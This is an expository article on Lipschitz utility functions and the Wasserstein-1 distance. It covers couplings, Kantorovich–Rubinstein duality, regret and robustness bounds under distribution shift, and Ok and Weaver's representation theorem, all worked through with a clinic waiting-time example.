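# Lipschitz utility functions and the Wasserstein-1 distance in learning theory

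## Utilities, outcome distributions and the distance between them

In decision theory, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is Lipschitz if the utilities of any two outcomes differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those outcomes. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W1, between two probability distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules fitted to data work on new cases, use the two ideas together to work out how much worse a decision rule fitted in one setting can do in another where the outcomes are distributed differently.

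### Expected utility and the Lipschitz constant

A decision rarely leads to one certain outcome. It leads to an outcome distribution P, meaning a set of outcomes with their probabilities. The expected utility of P is

E_P[u] = Σ P(x)·u(x),

with an integral in place of the sum when the outcomes form a continuum. In plain words, it is the average utility, with likelier outcomes counting for more. The slogan of expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Learning theorists more often work with a loss, which is a utility with the sign reversed.

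Suppose a clinic has learned a rule for assigning patients to queues from its own records. At the site where the records come from, the rule leads to a distribution P of waits: 10 or 20 minutes, each with probability 0.5. At a second site, the same rule leads to a distribution Q: 12 minutes (probability 0.5), 20 minutes (0.4) or 60 minutes (0.1). The mean wait is 15 minutes under P and 20 under Q.

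A ground metric d defines how far apart, and so how dissimilar, two outcomes are. It gives every pair of outcomes x and y a number d(x, y) that is never negative, is zero only when x = y, and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going through a third outcome never shortens the distance. For waiting times, the natural choice is the difference in minutes, |x − y|. If an outcome consists of a wait and a bill, somebody has to decide how many minutes of waiting count as much as one pound on the bill, because the mathematics does not determine this.

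The Lipschitz constant of u is the smallest number L such that

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) for all outcomes x and y.

Utility never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Here L is in utility per minute, so measuring the waits in hours multiplies it by 60. Doubling every utility doubles L without changing which distribution ranks higher.

A patient who minds every minute equally has the linear utility u(x) = −x, for which L = 1. A patient who minds each minute equally up to 30 minutes, and doesn't mind any after that, has the capped linear utility u(x) = −min(x, 30). Its steepest part has slope −1, so L is again 1. The logarithm of an amount of money also has L = 1 if the amount is never below 1, because its slope at x is 1/x. This slope grows without limit as x approaches 0, so the logarithm has no Lipschitz constant over all positive amounts.

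The square root fails to be Lipschitz near 0 in the same way. Going from 0 to 0.01 raises √x by 0.1, which is ten times the distance, and going from 0 to 0.0001 raises it by 0.01, which is a hundred times the distance. This ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so no fixed L works. For outcomes of 1 or more, √x is Lipschitz with L = 1/2. Whether a utility is Lipschitz therefore depends on the range of outcomes as well as on the formula.

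Many real targets are pass/fail thresholds, which are not Lipschitz. For example, a target might assign utility 1 to a patient seen within 30 minutes and 0 to any patient seen later. Waits of 30 and 30.01 minutes differ by only 0.01 minutes, but their utilities differ by 1. As the second wait approaches 30 minutes, the ratio of the utility difference to the time difference eventually exceeds any constant L.

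### Couplings and the Wasserstein-1 distance

A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution γ of two outcomes X and Y in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. It describes a plan for moving probability, where γ(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y. With finitely many outcomes, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers whose rows add up to the probabilities in P and whose columns add up to those in Q (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, *Statistical Optimal Transport*, 2024). A coupling always exists, since X and Y can be drawn independently.

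The Wasserstein-1 distance is the expected ground distance under the cheapest coupling:

W1(P, Q) = min over couplings γ of E_γ[d(X, Y)].

It is the average distance that probability travels when nobody wastes any movement. (On some awkward outcome spaces couplings only approach the minimum. In ordinary Euclidean space, Chewi and colleagues prove, some coupling reaches it.)

For the clinic, the best coupling is this table:

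| | 12 min under Q | 20 min under Q | 60 min under Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min under P | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 min under P | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

Half of the probability moves 2 minutes, from 10 to 12. Another 0.4 stays put at 20. The last 0.1 moves 40 minutes, from 20 to 60. So

W1(P, Q) = 0.5·2 + 0.1·40 = 5 minutes.

The independent coupling would move probability by an average of 9 minutes, because it sends some of the 10-minute waits to 60 and some of the 20-minute waits back to 12. Every coupling must move probability by an average of at least 5 minutes, because the mean has to rise from 15 to 20 and each minute of average movement can raise it by at most 1 minute.

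W1 is itself a metric, since it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, is symmetric, and satisfies the triangle inequality. When each distribution puts all its probability on a single outcome, W1 equals the ground distance d between the two outcomes. The choice of d therefore affects both L and W1. If every pair of different outcomes were at distance 1, W1 would equal the total variation distance, and a 10-minute wait would be as far from a 12-minute wait as from a 60-minute one.

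The 1 in Wasserstein-1 is the value of p in a family of distances W_p. To compute W_p, we average d(X, Y) to the power p and take the p-th root. Higher powers give long moves more weight, and W1 is always the smallest distance in the family. For the clinic, W2 is the square root of 0.5·2² + 0.1·40², or about 12.7 minutes.

### The formula on the line

When outcomes are numbers and distance is |x − y|, there is no need to search through couplings. Write F_P(t) for the probability under P of an outcome no greater than t. This is the cumulative distribution function of P. Then

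W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt,

which is the area between the two cumulative curves.

In their proof, Chewi and colleagues add up the amount of probability that crosses each point t. This gives the total distance because probability that moves from x to y crosses every point in between. Under P an amount F_P(t) starts at or below t, and under Q an amount F_Q(t) must end there, so any plan has to move at least |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| across t. A plan that keeps everything in order, matching the shortest waits under P to the shortest waits under Q and so on upwards, attains this minimum at every t. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, reach the same plan using copulas, which are functions that describe how two random variables depend on each other. They find that the best coupling is the one with perfect positive dependence.

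In the example, F_P is 0.5 and F_Q is 0 between 10 and 12 minutes, which gives an area of 0.5·2 = 1. The curves coincide from 12 to 20. From 20 to 60, F_P is 1 and F_Q is 0.9, which adds an area of 0.1·40 = 4, so W1 is 5. De Angelis and Gray show that if one variable is larger than the other at every quantile, W1 is the difference of the means. Their proof still works when some quantiles are equal, as they are for the waits that stay at 20, and the difference of the means here is also 20 − 15 = 5.

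When outcomes have two or more numerical coordinates, no explicit formula for the distance seems to exist, as Vershik notes in *Kantorovich metric*. If there are finitely many outcomes, a computer can still find the best table by solving a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints.

One patient in ten accounts for four of the five minutes. If that patient waited ten hours instead of one, W1 would be 59 minutes, although the other nine tenths of the distribution had not changed. With a long enough tail, W1 is infinite. Suppose the wait is 2 minutes with probability 1/2, 4 minutes with probability 1/4, 8 minutes with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each term adds one minute to the mean, so the mean is infinite, and any plan for turning P into this distribution moves probability an infinite distance on average. The linear utility −x also has no finite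 expectation under this distribution.

These two failures go together. Ok and Weaver (2021) prove in *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* that every Lipschitz function has a finite expectation under a distribution exactly when the average distance from some fixed outcome e is finite. If that average distance is finite, the average of u is finite too, because |u(x)| is at most |u(e)| + L·d(x, e) by the definition of a Lipschitz function. The converse holds because the distance from e is itself a Lipschitz function, with constant 1. On the line, the condition is that the distribution has a finite mean, which is why the definition of W1 requires both distributions to have one.

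### Where the distance and its names come from

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to carry a pile of earth into a ditch with as little hauling as possible. In the modern statement of his problem, all the earth at one spot must go to a single destination. The clinic example then has no solution, because P has two lumps of probability, Q has three, and lumps can't be split. Kantorovich's *On the Translocation of Masses* (1942) allowed mass from one place to go to several. It defined the least work needed to turn one distribution of mass into another and proposed this quantity as a metric. Its practical examples were assigning railway deliveries to customers and levelling a piece of land.

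Kantorovich's student Gennadii Rubinstein made the link with Lipschitz functions fifteen years later. According to the recollections in *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007), Rubinstein explained in the spring of 1957 how Kantorovich's test for an optimal plan becomes a theorem about Lipschitz functions, now called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

The distance is named after Leonid Vaserstein, whose work on it came later still. In *Markov Processes over Denumerable Products of Spaces, Describing Large Systems of Automata*, Vaserstein (1969) looked for conditions under which a random process has only one stationary distribution. The term "Vasershtein distance" first appeared a year later in a paper by Roland Dobrushin, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Wasserstein metric*, and English-speaking authors settled on the spelling with a W. Vaserstein's web page of references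 to the distance, *Markov processes on product of spaces*, lists five spellings of his surname.

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini had studied the same quantity on the real line in 1914, before any of these people, as a measure of discrepancy between two distributions. According to Rachev's *The Monge-Kantorovich Mass Transference Problem and Its Stochastic Applications*, Gini's successors proved the area formula, Salvemini for discrete distributions in 1943 and Dall'Aglio later for the rest. Donald Ornstein rediscovered the distance in ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems. Computer scientists call it the earth mover's distance, a name that *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) explains with a pile of soil in a garden. Vershik puts the number of names for the distance at a dozen.

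Historians of the subject tend to favour Kantorovich's name. Chewi and colleagues agree that "Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance" would be the right term but use "Wasserstein". Both names appear in learning theory. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses "Wasserstein distance" for the family and "Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance" as another name for W1.

### What a change of distribution can cost

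For the patient who minds every minute equally, expected utility falls from −15 at the first site to −20 at the second, a loss of 5. For the patient who stops minding after half an hour, it falls from −15 to −17, a loss of only 2, although L is 1 for both patients and the shift is the same. Calculating these losses requires the whole utility function and both distributions. People who use a learned rule often know much less, perhaps only a limit L on how steeply utility can change between neighbouring outcomes and an estimate of W1, how far the outcomes have moved. If only L and W1 are known, how much expected utility can be lost when Q replaces P?

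## Why expected utility changes by at most L times W1

The answer is L·W1. For any utility function u with Lipschitz constant L, and any P and Q with a finite average distance from some fixed outcome,

|E_P[u] − E_Q[u]| ≤ L·W1(P, Q).

The clinic's two sites are 5 minutes apart in W1, so a patient whose utility changes by at most 1 per minute loses at most 5 in expected utility by moving from the first site to the second. The bound doesn't depend on the unit of time, because changing the unit multiplies L and divides W1 by the same factor.

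### The proof from a coupling

Take any coupling γ of P and Q, and draw a pair of outcomes (X, Y) from it. X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q, so

E_P[u] − E_Q[u] = E_γ[u(X) − u(Y)].

The size of an average is at most the average of the sizes:

|E_γ[u(X) − u(Y)]| ≤ E_γ|u(X) − u(Y)|.

The Lipschitz condition holds for every pair of outcomes, so it also holds on average:

E_γ|u(X) − u(Y)| ≤ L·E_γ[d(X, Y)].

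This inequality holds for every coupling γ, and the difference in expected utility does not depend on γ. We can therefore choose the coupling with the smallest expected distance, which makes the right-hand side L·W1(P, Q) and completes the proof.

The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions or the number of dimensions. Any coupling gives a valid bound, though a suboptimal one gives a larger bound. For example, the independent coupling of the two sites gives 9 instead of 5. This helps when W1 is too hard to compute. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) notes that computing the distance exactly is intractable in high dimensions, even between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on two points.

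In the clinic example, both inequalities in the proof hold with equality for the utility "minus minutes", because every move in the best coupling makes a wait longer and every extra minute lowers utility by exactly 1. The loss is therefore the full 5. For the utility capped at 30 minutes, the tenth of the probability that moves from 20 to 60 minutes loses utility only over the first 10 of those 40 minutes, so the loss is 0.5·2 + 0.1·10 = 2. The Lipschitz step also counts the other 30 minutes, so the bound exceeds the loss by 0.1·30 = 3.

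The other inequality does not account for cancellation. Suppose a third site has waits of 12 or 18 minutes, each with probability 0.5. Its W1 distance from the first site is 2 minutes, because half of the probability moves from 10 to 12 and the other half from 20 to 18. But the mean is still 15, so a patient whose utility is "minus minutes" has the same expected utility at both sites.

### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

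A cleverer proof can't improve on L·W1 if it has to cover every utility with constant L. This follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

W1(P, Q) = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]), over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The coupling argument shows that no such f can give more than W1. Finding an f that gives exactly W1 is harder.

Kuhn and colleagues explain the idea by imagining a contractor who offers to haul the earth. The contractor buys earth at each starting point x for a price φ(x) and sells it back at each destination y for a price ψ(y). The owner accepts only if ψ(y) − φ(x) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y, since otherwise it would be cheaper to haul the earth without the contractor. The contractor can therefore earn at most the cost of the cheapest plan. With finitely many outcomes, the duality theorem of linear programming shows that the contractor earns exactly that cost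 under the best acceptable price list. A more general theorem by Kantorovich covers the other cases.

We still need to turn the two price lists into one function. *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (2010) does this in two steps, restated here in the contractor's terms. First, the contractor raises each selling price ψ(y) as far as the owner will accept, to the smallest value of φ(x) + d(x, y) over all x. Each φ(x) + d(x, y) has Lipschitz constant 1 as a function of y, so ψ does too. Then the contractor lowers each buying price φ(x) as far as possible, to the largest value of ψ(y) − d(x, y) over all y. Because ψ now has Lipschitz constant 1, this largest value is ψ(x). The buying and selling prices are therefore equal, and the contractor earns E_Q[ψ] − E_P[ψ]. Setting f = −ψ gives the theorem.

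Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved the theorem for distributions on a bounded region, and later proofs cover all distributions with a finite mean distance. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) shows that some function reaches the maximum rather than only approaching it. Multiplying that function by L gives a utility with Lipschitz constant L whose expected value falls by exactly L·W1.

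For the first two sites, minus the wait in minutes is such a utility. For the first and third sites, |x − 15| is one, because its mean falls from 5 to 3. It would be unusual for a patient to prefer waits as far from 15 minutes as possible, but somebody who knows only L and W1 cannot rule that preference out.

Duality also gives a way to check that a coupling is optimal. As *Functional Analysis* (2021) notes, every coupling gives an upper bound on W1 and every function with Lipschitz constant 1 gives a lower bound, so a coupling is optimal if the two bounds are equal. The clinic's table gives an upper bound of 5 and "minus minutes" gives a lower bound of 5, so W1 is 5, and there is no need to search through other couplings. The capped utility would only have shown that W1 is at least 2.

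### From values to decisions

So far the rule has stayed the same and only the distribution has changed. But when someone has to choose between actions, the action that looks best under P may not be best under Q. Regret measures how much expected utility they lose under Q by choosing that action instead of the best one.

Let x now be a quantity that the decision does not influence, with distribution P in the data and Q in use, and let u_a(x) be the utility of action a when the quantity is x. Suppose every u_a has Lipschitz constant at most L. Let a be the best action under P and b the best under Q. The regret of a under Q is

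E_Q[u_b] − E_Q[u_a] = (E_Q[u_b] − E_P[u_b]) + (E_P[u_b] − E_P[u_a]) + (E_P[u_a] − E_Q[u_a]).

The middle bracket is at most zero, because a is the best action under P. Each of the other two is at most L·W1(P, Q), so

regret ≤ 2L·W1(P, Q).

*Diff2SP* (Sun and Liu, 2026) uses this bound for planning in power systems. P is the distribution of demand, wind and sunshine that a generative model produces, Q is the real one, and the bound limits the extra cost of the plan in terms of the model's error. If the learned action's expected utility under P is within δ of the best, the middle bracket is at most δ and the regret is at most 2L·W1 + δ. If the outcome distributions P_a and Q_a depend on the action a, the same argument works with the largest W1(P_a, Q_a) over the actions.

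The best achievable expected utility changes by at most L·W1, as Kuhn and colleagues show. The second L·W1 in the regret bound comes from having chosen under the wrong distribution, and in general it is unavoidable. Suppose two bets have utilities x and −x. If x is certainly 0 under P, the bets tie, so −x is an optimal choice. If x is certainly ε under Q, that choice has a regret of 2ε, which is exactly 2L·W1.

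Most alternatives are less opposed than that. Let w = u_b − u_a be the advantage of b over a, and let M be the largest Lipschitz constant that the difference between any two actions' utilities can have. The regret is E_Q[w], and E_P[w] is at most zero, so

regret ≤ E_Q[w] − E_P[w] ≤ M·W1(P, Q).

M is never more than 2L, and it can be far smaller, because whatever affects all actions equally drops out of the difference.

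Suppose the clinic can hire an agency nurse, who shortens every wait by a fifth at a cost the clinic values at 3.5 minutes per patient. If x is the wait without the nurse, the clinic's utility is −x if it does not hire and −0.8x − 3.5 if it does. The advantage of hiring is w(x) = 0.2x − 3.5, so M = 0.2. At the first site the mean wait is 15 minutes and the mean advantage is −0.5, so the clinic does not hire. At the second site the mean wait is 20 minutes and the mean advantage is +0.5, so a clinic that keeps its decision from the first site has a regret of 0.5. The first bound on this regret is 10 and the second is 1.

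Subtracting a's lead over b under P gives a sharper bound, regret ≤ M·W1 − (E_P[u_a] − E_P[u_b]). In this example the bound is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the actual regret. So if an action's expected utility under P exceeds every other action's by at least M·W1, that action is still the best under Q. This is often more useful to a decision-maker than a bound on regret, because it guarantees that the shift doesn't change the best choice.

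When actions are continuous, such as the parameters of a model, M shrinks as the two actions approach each other. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) studies data that react to the deployed decision, as when applicants adapt to a classifier. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao call a linear bound on the change in loss "far too crude" for analysing algorithms, whose progress depends on differences between losses. By integrating the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters along the line from a to b, they show that the difference in expected loss between a and b changes by at most β·‖a − b‖·W1, where β is the Lipschitz constant of that gradient in the data. Here β·‖a − b‖ takes the place of M.

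For smooth problems, the regret from a small shift is much smaller than the linear bounds suggest. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao also show that the gradient of the expected loss changes by at most β·W1. If the parameters can take any value, and the expected loss under Q has curvature at least c in every direction, then the best parameters under P and Q are at most (β/c)·W1 apart. Putting this distance into the previous bound gives a regret of at most (β²/c)·W1², so halving the shift divides the bound by four. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for linear regression, 4κ·W2(P, Q)², where κ depends on P. It uses W2 because squared error grows too fast to be Lipschitz on an unbounded space. The nurse's decision is yes-or-no, and there the regret can grow in proportion to the shift.

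### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

Often nobody knows Q, but somebody can defend a limit ε on how far it lies from P. The candidates then form a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within W1 distance ε of P. The basic bound applies to each of them, so

E_Q[u] ≥ E_P[u] − L·ε for every Q in the ball.

*A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee in this form for a fleet of electric taxis. Its ground metric treats smooth changes in demand between neighbouring districts as smaller than scattered changes, so both L and ε depend on the city's map.

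This lower bound is exact when the loss is convex (so utility is concave) and outcomes can lie anywhere in the space. Kuhn and colleagues state this for a P that weights all data points equally. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) extends it to unequal weights when the loss is the maximum of several linear functions.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example of what the worst case can look like. Suppose the outcome is always 0 under P, and the loss is zero for outcomes up to 1 and then rises by 1 per unit, so L = 1. Moving all the probability by a small ε leaves the expected loss at zero. Moving a probability of 1/n by a distance of nε gives a distribution at the same W1 distance from P, but once nε exceeds 1, it raises the expected loss to ε − 1/n. As n grows, this approaches the bound L·ε = ε, although no distribution within W1 distance ε of P reaches it.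 The worst case therefore involves an ever smaller chance of an ever larger loss. If no outcome can exceed 2, the worst case is instead to move a probability of ε/2 to 2, which gives an expected loss of ε/2, half the bound.

With a capped utility, the lower bound can be far below the true worst case, depending on where P lies and how large ε is. At the clinic's first site, expected utility with the 30-minute cap is −15. For ε = 5 the bound is −20, which is exact because waits of 15 and 25 minutes instead of 10 and 20 attain it. The actual second site is also at distance 5, but its expected utility is only −17. For ε = 20 the bound is −35, although this utility never falls below −30. At a clinic where every patient already waits 40 minutes, longer waits cannot lower the capped utility, but the bound still falls by 1 for every minute of ε.

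A formula that Kuhn and colleagues give, written here for utilities, corrects this. Under mild conditions on u, the worst expected utility in the ball is the largest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

E_P[m_λ(x)] − λ·ε, where m_λ(x) is the lowest value of u(z) + λ·d(x, z) over all outcomes z.

An imaginary opponent moves each outcome x to the z that minimizes u(z) plus a penalty of λ per unit of distance moved. At λ = L, moving never lowers this total, so m_λ(x) = u(x) and the formula returns E_P[u] − L·ε. A smaller λ can give a better guarantee. For the capped utility and ε = 20, λ = 0 gives the correct −30. Such a guarantee requires knowing u and P, not just L. Even L can be hard to obtain in high dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues describe a simple family of convex losses for which computing it is NP-hard.

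Distributionally robust training is based on choosing the action with the best worst case over the ball. Guo proves that if the true distribution lies in the ball and is at most r from its centre, the regret of such an action is at most L·(ε + r). With ε = r this is 2L·r, which is also the guarantee for the ordinary best action under P, so the bound gives no reason to prefer robust training.

### Passing a shift through an outcome map

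Data usually describe inputs, such as the patients who arrive, while utility depends on outcomes. Suppose a map T turns inputs into outcomes, and the distance between two outcomes is at most K times the distance between their inputs. Applying T to both inputs in each pair from the optimal coupling gives a coupling of the two outcome distributions, with an average distance at most K times that of the inputs. So if the input distribution shifts by ε in W1, the outcome distribution shifts by at most K·ε, and expected utility changes by at most L·K·ε.

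If one point on a severity score changes a patient's wait by at most 3 minutes, and the distributions of scores at two sites are 0.5 points apart in W1, then the distributions of waits are at most 1.5 minutes apart in W1. The same bound holds when patients with the same score can have different waits by chance, as long as the distributions of waits for any two scores differ in W1 by at most 3 minutes per point between the scores.

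This requires T to be the same at both sites. If the second site is short of doctors and the wait for the same score differs by up to δ minutes, the bound on the outcome shift grows by δ, by the triangle inequality. It also requires the rule to have no jumps. A rule that sends everybody with a score above 7 to a fast queue has no finite K, because scores of 6.99 and 7.01 can lead to very different waits.

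When several maps are composed, their Lipschitz constants multiply, so each map must have one. In the taxi study, a simulator turns demand and travel times into the next state of the fleet, and a neural network estimates the value of that state. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the combination is Lipschitz, citing the network's smooth activation functions and limited range of inputs. These properties give the network a Lipschitz constant, but the simulator must have one too.

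### Utilities too steep for any L

The square root has no Lipschitz constant near 0, but it is still continuous there, and a version of the bound survives. Replace the straight line L·t by a concave, increasing function ω with ω(0) = 0 such that

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ ω(d(x, y)) for all outcomes x and y.

Such a function is a modulus of continuity. For the square root, ω(t) = √t works. The proof runs as before until the last step, which now gives an average of ω(d(X, Y)). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. With the cheapest coupling this gives

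|E_P[u] − E_Q[u]| ≤ ω(W1(P, Q)).

For the square root, the bound still goes to zero as the shift does, but the shift has to be a hundred times smaller to make the bound ten times smaller.

A bend in ω can also help when utility is Lipschitz. If utility varies by at most B, then ω(t) = min(L·t, B) is a valid choice, and no shift can lower expected utility by more than B. Skipping Jensen's inequality tightens the bound further. If ω is zero only at 0, then ω(d(x, y)) is a metric, and u has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to it. *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* proves duality for any metric with a mild continuity property, so the theory also applies to the new metric. For the capped utility, the new distance between two waits is min(|x − y|, 30). The clinic's table then moves probability an average of 0.5·2 + 0.1·30 = 4, so the bound on the loss drops from 5 to 4. The true loss is 2.

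A pass/fail target has no ω that goes to zero with the distance, so threshold utilities need other tools.

### Risk measures in place of expectations

Some decision-makers want to give bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. A distorted mean does this by sorting the outcomes from worst to best and averaging them with unequal weights. The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show that distorted means satisfy the same bound as expected utilities, with the largest weight in place of L. On the real line, W1 is the average absolute gap between the two distributions' quantiles, so the weighted average of the gaps is at most the largest weight times W1.

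For CVaR the largest weight is 1/α, which is 10 for the worst tenth and 4 for the worst quarter. The clinic's worst tenth of waits averages 20 minutes at the first site and 60 at the second, a change of 40, within the bound of 10·5 = 50. The average for the worst quarter rises from 20 minutes to 36, a change of 16, within the bound of 4·5 = 20. The guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/α as the tail gets smaller. Exponential utility is another common way to express caution, and Marthe and colleagues note that its L grows exponentially with the range of possible returns.

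Several risk measures satisfy the same kind of bound. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) calls a risk measure ρ Lipschitz if |ρ(P) − ρ(Q)| ≤ L·W1(P, Q). Its examples are CVaR; spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages that emphasise bad outcomes; and utility-based shortfall risk, the amount of money needed to make a position acceptable. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) puts these three in one class and puts cumulative prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, two models of how people distort probabilities, in a second class with a different continuity property. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) covers a whole family of risk measures with another coupling proof. It writes each measure as the largest average product of outcomes and weights, then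 joins the coupling of P and Q to the coupling of Q with its weights.

Value at risk, which is a single quantile, has no such bound. *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (2019) excludes value at risk from its stability results because this measure is not continuous. At the clinic's second site, exactly nine tenths of patients wait 20 minutes or less, so the 90th percentile is 20 minutes. If one patient in a thousand moves from a 20-minute wait to a 60-minute one, the W1 distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.04 minutes, but the 90th percentile jumps to 60 minutes.

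## Which preferences have a Lipschitz utility, and how they rank distributions

The bound L·W1 applies to anyone whose utility function is Lipschitz with constant L. An observer can't see a person's utility function, but at most which of two outcome distributions the person prefers. Ok and Weaver worked out the conditions these preferences must satisfy for a Lipschitz utility to represent them.

### What the classical theorem leaves open

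Write p ≿ q if a person finds p at least as good as q, where p and q are any two outcome distributions and not necessarily a source and a target. The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derives a utility function from conditions on this relation. It must be transitive and complete, where complete means that the person can compare any two distributions. It must satisfy independence, which says that adding the same chance λ < 1 of the same distribution r to both sides never changes a preference:

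p ≿ q if and only if (1−λ)p + λr ≿ (1−λ)q + λr.

The relation must also be continuous, meaning that if p_n ≿ q_n for every n, and the distributions p_n and q_n converge to p and q, then p ≿ q. In the version that Ok and Weaver start from, a relation meets these conditions exactly when there is a continuous, bounded function u such that p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u].

Utility has to be bounded here because the person must rank every distribution, including those with infinite means. A risk-averse person would rather receive a gamble's mean for certain than take the gamble, so their utility is concave, and a concave function on the whole number line is bounded only if it is constant. The theorem therefore can't describe a risk-averse person who ranks all distributions of gains and losses.

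The theorem also does not limit how steep u can be. Its continuity condition depends on which sequences of outcomes converge, but not on how far apart outcomes are. For example, the square root satisfies the condition on [0, 1], even though its slope grows without bound near 0.

Completeness is also a strong assumption, since a patient may have no firm view on whether ten minutes less waiting is worth three pounds. When the outcomes form a compact space, such as a closed and bounded interval, preferences that need not be complete can be represented by a family of utilities instead of a single one. Then p ≿ q means that every utility in the family has at least as high an expected value under p as under q. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) characterises such preferences when there are countably many outcomes, and shows that the same characterisation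 fails when there are uncountably many. The type of continuity also matters, since some versions restrict the family to bounded utilities.

### An axiom about mixtures

Ok and Weaver make two changes. They ask the person to rank only distributions with a finite average distance from some fixed outcome, which are the ones W1 can handle. And they replace continuity with an axiom that refers to the metric:

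If q ≿ p is false, there is a K > 0 such that (1−λ)q + λq′ ≿ (1−λ)p + λp′ is also false for all p′ and q′ and every λ < K/(K + W1(p′, q′)).

Suppose a person does not find q as good as p, and we replace a small share λ of p with p′ and the same share of q with q′. If q′ is much better than p′, a large enough λ can make up for q's disadvantage. The axiom sets a minimum λ for this to happen, which is larger the closer p′ and q′ are to each other. The constant K in the axiom may depend on p and q, but not on p′ and q′.

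The patient who minds every minute equally prefers the clinic's first site (p, mean wait 15 minutes) to its second (q, mean wait 20), and K = 5 works. Let p′ be a certain wait of 60 minutes and q′ a certain wait of 15, so that W1(p′, q′) = 45. The critical value of λ is then 5/(5 + 45) = 0.1. The means confirm this, since (1 − λ)p + λp′ has mean wait 15 + 45λ and (1 − λ)q + λq′ has mean wait 20 − 5λ, which are equal at λ = 0.1.

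Ok and Weaver motivate the formula informally with odds. Let K be the distance that p′ and q′ must be apart before an even chance of getting them can reverse the comparison. If they are less than 2K apart, a one-in-three chance should not reverse it. In general, the distance required should grow in proportion to the odds against getting them. This scaling is the real assumption, and it rules out people for whom a tiny difference between outcomes can matter out of all proportion to its size.

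For complete preferences, the largest K that works is (E_p[u] − E_q[u])/L, the difference in expected utility converted into a distance. By the basic bound, p is still preferred to q if each distribution moves by less than K/2 in W1. The patient would still prefer the first site if the distribution of waits at each site shifted by less than 2.5 minutes in W1.

### The theorem and its proof

Ok and Weaver's main theorem covers incomplete preferences as well. A transitive relation in which every distribution is at least as good as itself satisfies independence and the new axiom if and only if there is a family of Lipschitz functions such that

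p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in the family.

One direction follows from the basic bound. If q ≿ p is false, some u in the family has a higher expectation under p than under q. We can rescale u so that L = 1 and call the difference in expectations K. The expectation of u under (1−λ)p + λp′ then exceeds its expectation under (1−λ)q + λq′ by at least (1−λ)K − λ·W1(p′, q′), which is positive whenever λ < K/(K + W1(p′, q′)).

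The proof of the other direction, from preferences to utilities, is geometric. The difference p − q assigns positive and negative mass to outcomes, with a total of zero. The multiples α(p − q) with α ≥ 0 form the Kantorovich–Rubinstein space, in which α(p − q) has length α·W1(p, q). Let C be the set of multiples for which p ≿ q. Independence makes C a convex cone and ensures that p ≿ q holds exactly when p − q is in C. Under the new axiom, if q ≿ p is false, every point less than K away from q − p lies outside C, so C is closed.

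If q ≿ p is false, then q − p lies outside the closed convex cone C. A hyperplane therefore separates them, so some continuous linear function is at least zero on C and negative at q − p. On this space, every continuous linear function is the expectation of some Lipschitz function u. Ranking distributions by the expectation of this u never contradicts the person's preferences, and it puts p above q. Taking one such u for every false statement q ≿ p gives the whole family.

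If preferences are complete, a single Lipschitz utility is enough, and any nonconstant u in the family will do. Since u never reverses a preference, it could fail only by giving p and q the same expectation when the person strictly prefers p. Suppose it does, and mix into p a tiny chance of some r with lower expected utility. (If no r has a lower one, mix one with a higher expected utility into q instead.) By the axiom, the person still strictly prefers the mixture to q, but u ranks it below q, so u reverses a preference, a contradiction.

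The resulting utilities can be unbounded, such as minus the number of minutes. On outcomes described by finitely many numbers, they also have a derivative almost everywhere, which the classical theorem does not guarantee. The theorem that gives these utilities doesn't determine L, because we can rescale u freely. With incomplete preferences, each utility in the family can have its own scale. To interpret L·W1, we have to choose a unit of utility, such as the value of one minute.

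Some risk measures that satisfy a W1 bound, such as CVaR, violate independence, so no expected utility represents them. Ok and Weaver show a weaker result for such preferences. A family of Lipschitz utilities represents the comparisons that still hold when both distributions are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third distribution.

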